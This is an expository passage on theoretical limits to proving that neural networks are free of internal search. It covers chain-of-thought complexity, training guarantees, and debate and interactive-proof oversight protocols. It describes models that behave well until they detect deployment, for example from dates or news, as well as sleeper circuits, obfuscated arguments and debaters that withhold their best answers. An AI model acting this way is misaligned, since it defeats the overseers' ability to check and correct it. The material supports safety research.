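A transformer can carry out a long computation by writing down intermediate results, because each token it generates becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, with suitable weights, a transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates by generating about T tokens. The table combines results from Kolaitis and Sengupta and from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) for idealized transformers whose numbers have about log n bits.

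| Tokens generated on an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

A theorem about one forward pass therefore implies little about a model that writes a long chain of thought, except that any computation longer than one pass has to go through the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. If we replace a constant-depth transformer's chain of thought with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

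The main example is multiplying a list of elements of A₅, a group of 60 permutations of five objects. For long lists, the theoretical ceiling on accuracy is that of a random guess, 1 in 60. Small transformers that wrote out the running product solved lists of 8 to 128 elements, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the running product. The ceiling is conditional, though. Circuits of logarithmic depth can solve this task, so proving that TC0 circuits can't would also prove that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

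On mathematics competition problems, where nobody knows the ceiling, erasing the chain of thought reduced open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models clearly use their chains, but this doesn't prove that a differently trained network would need one.

### The missing lower bound

To rule out a search, we also need to prove that it takes more resources than the network has. Existing theorems about circuit size are nearly useless for this. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) notes that the best lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are still about 5n gates, where n is the number of input bits. For a function of 1,000 bits, that is 5,000 gates, and a network with a few dozen 8-bit multiplications has more than that.

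Limiting depth looks more promising than limiting size, because networks have much less depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve general planning problems in which actions have uncertain effects. But this would only rule out low-depth circuits that solve every instance of the problem.

Without the condition, the natural proofs barrier applies again. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, constant-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial width can compute everything in TC0. Proving that no such transformer can solve a given planning problem would therefore prove that the problem is outside TC0. No natural proof can show this if TC0 contains strong pseudorandom functions.

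*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) explains that the natural proofs barrier also applies to more modest goals, such as proving that a certain search needs 100 layers and cannot fit into 60. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can probably compute pseudorandom functions, so natural proofs are not expected to separate any two constant depths of 4 or more.

Narrow transformers are an exception. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, given a prompt that lists the functions' values, like looking up someone's manager, then the manager's office, then the office's telephone number. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do this with very few parameters, but one with L layers can't unless its width grows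 as a power of the prompt length.

The proof uses the fact that in most language models, each token can receive information only from earlier tokens. It treats groups of tokens as people exchanging short messages and shows that too little information reaches the end of the prompt. If every token could receive information from every other token, similar lower bounds would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

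The theorem applies when the number of attention heads, times their dimension, times the bits per number, is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length in tokens and L is the number of layers. A model with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 65,536, or 2¹⁶. If it has one layer, the theorem covers it only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens. If it has two, the prompts must have at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem is unconditional and addresses the right architecture, but it doesn't yet constrain any real model.

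### Could diagonalization or Williams's method help?

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier and gives unconditional limits on transformers. The space hierarchy theorem, which is proved by diagonalization, shows that some problems in PSPACE need more than logarithmic memory. Logarithmic memory is enough to evaluate the TC0 circuits in Chiang's theorem, so no constant-depth transformer can decide in a single pass whether an arbitrary Boolean formula with quantifiers is true. These formulas can be turned into two-player games, so no such transformer can recognise the winning positions in all of these games in one pass.

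This theorem is about a kind of planning, but that problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The theorem doesn't rule out a network that plans well in most games, or in all games below some size.

Diagonalization can also show that more generated text makes transformers more powerful. It is awkward to diagonalize over transformers directly because there is no natural way for one transformer to take another as input and simulate it. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, go through ordinary programs instead. A simplified version of their argument, for inputs of length n, is:

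1. A program can simulate a transformer that writes n tokens in well under n³ steps. In the other direction, a transformer can simulate n⁴ program steps by writing about n⁴ tokens.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problem takes n⁴ steps but can't be solved in n³. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with n⁴ tokens than with n.
3. Suppose n^1.5 tokens were no better than n. By padding inputs with meaningless symbols, one can then show that n² tokens are no better than n^1.5, that n^2.5 are no better than n², and so on up to n⁴. This contradicts step 2.

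The same argument works for any exponent above 1, so even n^1.01 tokens let a model solve more problems than n tokens do. But the hard problem comes from the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, which constructs it specifically so that no fast program can solve it. Le and colleagues don't show that any familiar planning task needs more text, and their method doesn't apply to models that write fewer than n tokens.

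Williams's method could at best put some problem in NEXP outside TC0. Such a problem may take exponential time, whereas the planning we want to rule out is presumably something that training can discover and computers can do reasonably fast. Ruling it out requires a lower bound for a problem in P.

### Small searches fit in shallow circuits

Even if planning problems were proven to lie outside TC0, TC0 circuits could still perform many searches. Finding the largest of n numbers takes only constant depth and, according to Chiang, doesn't require threshold gates. If a shallow circuit can compute one candidate's score, 1,000 copies of it can score 1,000 candidates in parallel. A circuit can then compare all 499,500 pairs of scores at once and output a candidate that loses no comparisons.

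Such a circuit would contain internal optimization under the definition sketched earlier if k, the limit on the number of candidates, is 1,000 or less. The loop in the fan controller is a small example, with four candidates. Limited depth makes a search difficult only when it has many stages that each depend on the results of the last, as when a chess program decides which lines to explore further.

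A network's size limits any search that scores every candidate separately. If a forward pass has 10¹² operations and scoring a candidate takes 1,000 of them, the network can score at most a billion candidates per pass. That is enough to score every plan made up of 29 yes-or-no decisions, so the limit offers little reassurance. It also doesn't apply to other types of search. For example, a method that works backwards from the destination finds the shortest of exponentially many routes without scoring each one.

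### Guarantees about training

A guarantee about the training procedure could apply to a network that has plenty of room for a search. The simplest results of this kind are generalization bounds. Suppose training chooses one of N possible networks, and the chosen network makes no mistakes on m independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

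(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln N is about 11 billion, so guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ examples. Testing the finished network on fresh data takes only the three million mentioned earlier, because the guarantee has to cover only that network, not all N. Tighter bounds account for which networks training is more likely to produce, but they too concern average behaviour on a fixed distribution, so they don't rule out an internal search.

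In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a learning algorithm that limits the damage from harmful internal optimizers without having to detect them. It imitates a human demonstrator by keeping a set of models of the demonstrator, updating their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and taking an action only to the extent that all the leading models agree on it.

For example, suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and give action B the rest. The algorithm takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the demonstrator what to do. Now suppose one model behaves well until there is an opportunity to do something terrible, and then gives that action probability 1. The correct model gives that action almost 0, and the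 bad model gives every other action 0, so the algorithm almost certainly asks the demonstrator.

Whenever the correct model is in the leading set, the algorithm is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. This bounds the probability of any event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator, and the requests for help become rare over time. The guarantee requires that one of the models is correct and that the algorithm can compute the probabilities. It doesn't rule out internal optimizers. One of the leading models may well be malign, but it can't cause an action unless the others agree.

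Researchers disagreed about whether this applies to neural networks. Critics pointed out that exact Bayesian inference takes so much computation that developers will use local search methods such as gradient descent, which produce one network rather than a set of alternatives. If gradient descent roughly finds the most probable model, that model could be deceptive even though a correct one exists. Supporters suggested training several networks from different random starting points and requiring them to agree. The critics answered that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so they might all be wrong together.

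A supporter then proposed training a single network in many synthetic environments and rewarding it for asking for help when it is unsure. If the real world is effectively one more draw from the same distribution, the network cannot distinguish deployment from training. If it then ran without failure in n test environments, each for as long as it will be deployed, its probability of failure in deployment would be around 1/n.

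The main objection was that a useful system has to learn about the real world, for example from text on the internet. It could then look for evidence that it has been deployed, such as the date or news that someone has factored a famous large number, and behave well until it finds some. By the end, both sides seemed to accept that the main difficulty, whichever learning algorithm one uses, is the theorem's assumption that the world resembles the training distribution.

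Some researchers hope for selection theorems, which describe the structure a system must have if a process such as training or evolution has optimized it. The best known are the coherence theorems, which show that agents satisfying certain consistency conditions behave as if they maximize expected utility. Human preferences violate these theorems' assumptions that an agent can rank all outcomes and that its preferences don't change over time or depend on how it reached its current situation.

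The conclusion is also only about behaviour. The existing theorems mostly show that selection produces structure (for example, that capable agents encode world models), but a safety proof has to show that selection avoids a certain structure.

A theorem about training may also fail to apply in practice because it describes an idealized procedure. Suppose we want to minimize w², starting at w = 1. If w moves continuously downhill, it approaches 0. But real gradient descent moves in steps. With a step size of 1.1, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so w goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and so on, moving further from 0 each time. The mistake is obvious here, but in a large network a finite step could carry training past a point where the idealized process would have turned towards a safe solution.

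### Most circuits may be safe, but is this one?

Counting arguments avoid the details of training by considering all circuits at once. A function of four bits has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions with a one-bit output. Suppose the training data specify the correct outputs on 12 of the inputs, and an output of 1 on any of the other four would be a disaster. We call a function a sleeper if it is correct on all the training data but outputs 1 on at least one of the other four inputs.

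Training returns one of the 16 functions that fit the data. Those 16 include all 15 sleepers, even though sleepers make up less than 0.03% of all functions.

In general, if a share u of all circuits is unsafe and a share q fits the training data, up to u/q of the circuits that fit may be unsafe. Here u/q is 15/16. The counting argument is useful only if unsafe circuits are much rarer than circuits that perform well, and circuits that perform well on a difficult task are extremely rare.

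In the same example, one of the 16 functions is safe, but proving that it exists doesn't show that training will find it. A proof that the smallest circuit for a task is free of internal optimization has the same limit, because training may not find the smallest circuit.

Training would have a 15/16 chance of producing a sleeper if it chose uniformly among the functions that fit, but it may favour some over others. If the correct output is 0 on all 12 training inputs, for example, a procedure that favours simple functions would probably choose the function that always outputs 0, which is safe. So an argument that most networks with good training performance are deceptive needs a theorem about which networks training favours, as does an argument that most are safe.

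A proof that most networks in a distribution are safe also limits the risk for a developer who can sample from that same distribution. Suppose someone proves that at least 99% of the networks from a particular randomized training procedure are safe. Then a developer who runs the procedure once gets a safe network with probability at least 99%. But a company that trains 1,000 networks this way could expect as many as ten unsafe ones, and the proof wouldn't show which ones.

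## Can an untrusted prover supply the proof?

A developer who cannot find a safety proof could ask a more capable AI system for one, and check it without trusting the system. But if NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short written proof of safety. An interactive proof like sum-check can sometimes replace a written proof. The verifier picks its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

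Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball, and a friend claims that they have different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls had the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

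Sum-check works for every claim in coNP, so a prover could convince a verifier that no input to a safe ReLU network produces a forbidden output, even if the network has no short written safety proof. But in general the prover has to add up values over all 2ⁿ inputs, which no computer can do for n = 1,000. A useful protocol needs an honest prover that runs in a reasonable time.

### Models that prove their own answers

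A model that is right 90% of the time may still be wrong on the question we care about. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove the answer to a simple, hand-written verifier. For every question, any prover has at most a small probability s of getting a wrong answer accepted. The guarantee about the model itself holds only on average over some distribution of questions. If the model proves a share β of its answers to the verifier, at least a share β − s of its answers are right.

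The test case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The table gives results for transformers with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000.

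| Training | Right answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the model in the second row answered 38.5% of the questions correctly but failed to prove those answers. Proving an answer is a different skill from finding it, and it took extra training.

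Learning to prove also made the models slightly less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and training a second model to translate the original's solutions into a checkable form. The paper's verifier only estimates the probability that a solution is correct, which is a weaker check than a hand-written verifier that provably rejects wrong answers.

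Interactive proofs can also cover claims about a whole system. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that decides whether a given system meets a specification in every state it can reach. But a model checker needs a mathematical specification, as does the verifier for common divisors. The method of Amit and colleagues also requires a separate model for each task.

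### When a step is a human judgement

Often the only available standard is human judgement. Theorists model the human as an oracle, which brings back the relativization problem. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write the person down as a circuit, so we can't turn their judgement into a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that, according to the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgement, and it doesn't apply to tasks like finding common divisors. Meeting it is also not enough, because a protocol can work with every oracle and still require more computation than an honest AI system can do.

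Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,024 clauses and claims that a particular lawyer would approve every one. Each clause is labeled with a ten-bit number. Sum-check could in principle show that the lawyer's approvals add up to 1,024, but in the last step the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a point whose ten coordinates are numbers like 5 and 7. No clause corresponds to that point, so the lawyer can't supply the value. The verifier could compute it from all 1,024 of the lawyer's answers, but then the protocol would save no work.

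*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol with one prover can efficiently verify all computations that query a random oracle. As with the oracles for which IP = PSPACE fails, a verifier that checks only a few of the claimed oracle answers will probably miss a single false one.

Chen, Kalai and Xi get around this for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. In the simplest version, the prover sends a short hash of the full list of questions and answers, which prevents it from changing the list later. The prover then uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that the list leads to the claimed result, and the verifier checks a small random sample of the answers against the oracle. If a false result requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, 100 checks have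 only a 0.6% chance of missing all the wrong ones.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) argues that robustness is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway. However, it uses contracts as an example because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one clause in 1,024 is bad, 100 random checks miss it about 90% of the time. Random checks are similarly unreliable for claims that a network never does something, since a single exception makes such a claim false.

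*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes the need for robustness by having the oracle digitally sign its answers. The prover shows that it has a valid signature for every answer it used, and anyone can check this short proof without consulting the oracle. The prover can update the proof after each step of a long conversation. But the lawyer still has to judge all 1,024 clauses once, so signatures mainly help when several people want to check the same result.

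An oracle also affects what the verifier learns. The man with the two balls learnt only that his friend's claim was true, and cryptographers call such a proof zero-knowledge. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that some computations with an oracle have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier may run for as long as the original computation did. In their example, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test but wants to keep its structure secret. A cheat could pick a random molecule and invent the results. The verifier can catch the cheat only by having the laboratory test that molecule, so an honest company would have to reveal its molecule too. Signed laboratory results solve this problem as well.

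If a second prover, a rival AI system, reads the contract and objects to clause 612, the lawyer only has to read that clause. This works with any oracle, because nobody needs answers about clauses that aren't in the contract.

| Protocol for the contract | Works with an oracle? | Clauses the lawyer reads | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check with one prover | No | All 1,024 | – |
| One prover with random checks | Only for robust claims | About 100 | A few bad clauses don't matter |
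| One prover with signed answers | Yes | All 1,024, once | The signer is honest |
| Two competing provers | Yes | 1 | One of them is honest and can find the bad clause |

### Debate with a written argument

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. They proved that such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, and that this stays true with any oracle. But their honest debater may need unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removes this requirement with a simple protocol:

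1. Debater A writes out every step of a computation, including the human judgements it predicts.
2. Debater B accepts the result or points to a step that A got wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the computation has T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. If A proposes a plan, the steps of the computation can be the steps of an argument that the plan will work. The protocol lets the participants question separate copies of a debater, which makes it harder for the debater to adapt a lie to earlier questions.

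*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. Suppose A writes down the value of every gate in a circuit with about a million gates, and B names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs, or 23 in total. Proving that debates need many more bits would be hard. A proof that a problem in NP with n input bits requires the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, whereas the best known lower bounds are about 5n.

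These counts assume that each step has one right answer. When people disagree, the 2023 protocol has A predict how often they would approve a step, and the judge tests the prediction by asking many people. The number of judgements then grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in individual judgements can affect the result. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so a constant number of judgements can still be large. Nobody would run the protocol with these numbers, and a version checked in Lean has different constants.

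The more basic limitation is that A has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. An AI system may have good reasons for a conclusion but be unable to break them down into steps that people could check, or the argument may be too long to write.

### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate avoids writing down the whole proof. Debater A splits a claim into a few subclaims, debater B picks one to dispute, A splits that one further, and so on until the judge can settle the question. But A may be able to hide a false step where neither debater can find it.

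Suppose A claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. B can run a fast test, like the one that showed 561 is not prime, and be confident that the number has a factor. A then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If B guesses a range each round and A splits it into ten again, the chance that B's range still contains a factor after six rounds is one in a million. Such obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments, without anyone designing them.

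Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw:

1. A, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. B, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. A picks a subclaim and says whether the probability B gives it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question for the human judge. In each round, A gains if B's probability was wrong in the direction A named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

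In the example, B can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be it, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If A can't locate the factor either and says that 90% is too low for some range, A gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an average of zero. A can gain on average only by knowing something about the subclaims that B's probabilities leave out.

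The main theorem covers arguments in general. Whatever strategy A uses, some estimator can keep A's average reward from dishonest arguments close to zero with a moderate amount of extra computation. The proof constructs B's probabilities by repeatedly adjusting them until A can't tell them from the truth. The extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. UK AISI lists reducing the computation the estimator needs as an open problem.

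An honest prover wins only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The estimator can defeat a correct but unstable argument by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

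If the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did, then ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. But if a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, the highest possible value, and claims that something is absent usually have this form. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work grows with ρ^(2(d+1)), where d is the number of rounds. With two subclaims per step and 20 rounds, the full argument has about a million steps, while this factor alone is about four trillion. So for proofs of absence, the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving over writing out the whole argument.

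### Applying the protocols to internal optimization

A proof that a network's answers are right does not rule out internal optimization. A prover could show that both fan controllers set all eight speeds correctly, although only one controller searches. To rule out internal optimization, the debaters would have to argue about the weights. The theory allows this, since the weights can be part of the input. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which trains provers and verifiers that have only query access to each other, suggests adding access to a model's internals, but nobody has yet worked this out for internal optimization.

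Without a definition, no one can hand-write a verifier of the kind that Amit and colleagues use. Debate partly solves this problem, because the judge can be an expert instead of a formula. The claim would then be that a careful expert who examined every part of the network would not find an unwanted search. But if experts consistently mistake some kind of search for a harmless computation, an honest debater can't correct them. UK AISI lists systematic human error as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies interactive proofs in which a person checks the answers and may make mistakes.

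Finding the evidence is harder. If a network contains a search that B can recognise, B can point to it. But if the search is disguised so well that neither debater can find it, A could claim in a recursive debate that each region of the network is harmless, just as it claimed that each range contained no factor. B would probably dispute the wrong region. Requiring a complete written argument would prevent this, but an argument covering every combination of sub-circuit and decoder would be far too long.

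Prover-estimator debate remedies only half of this problem. B can express doubt about the regions, and A can't show that the doubt is misplaced, so the network doesn't pass. But a harmless network would also fail if A couldn't find evidence that it is harmless. To certify such a network, somebody still has to supply an explanation of how it works, perhaps one built up during training, as the Alignment Research Center hopes.

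The debaters are learned circuits too, and could have unwanted goals. UK AISI lists exploration hacking as one danger, where a debater avoids giving its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses debate to reward the right behaviour, not to inspect a model for hidden goals, and relies on continued training during deployment to correct models that have learned something else. The sketch claims that this is sufficient only in low-stakes contexts, where no single mistake does serious harm, so it does not cover a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause a catastrophe.
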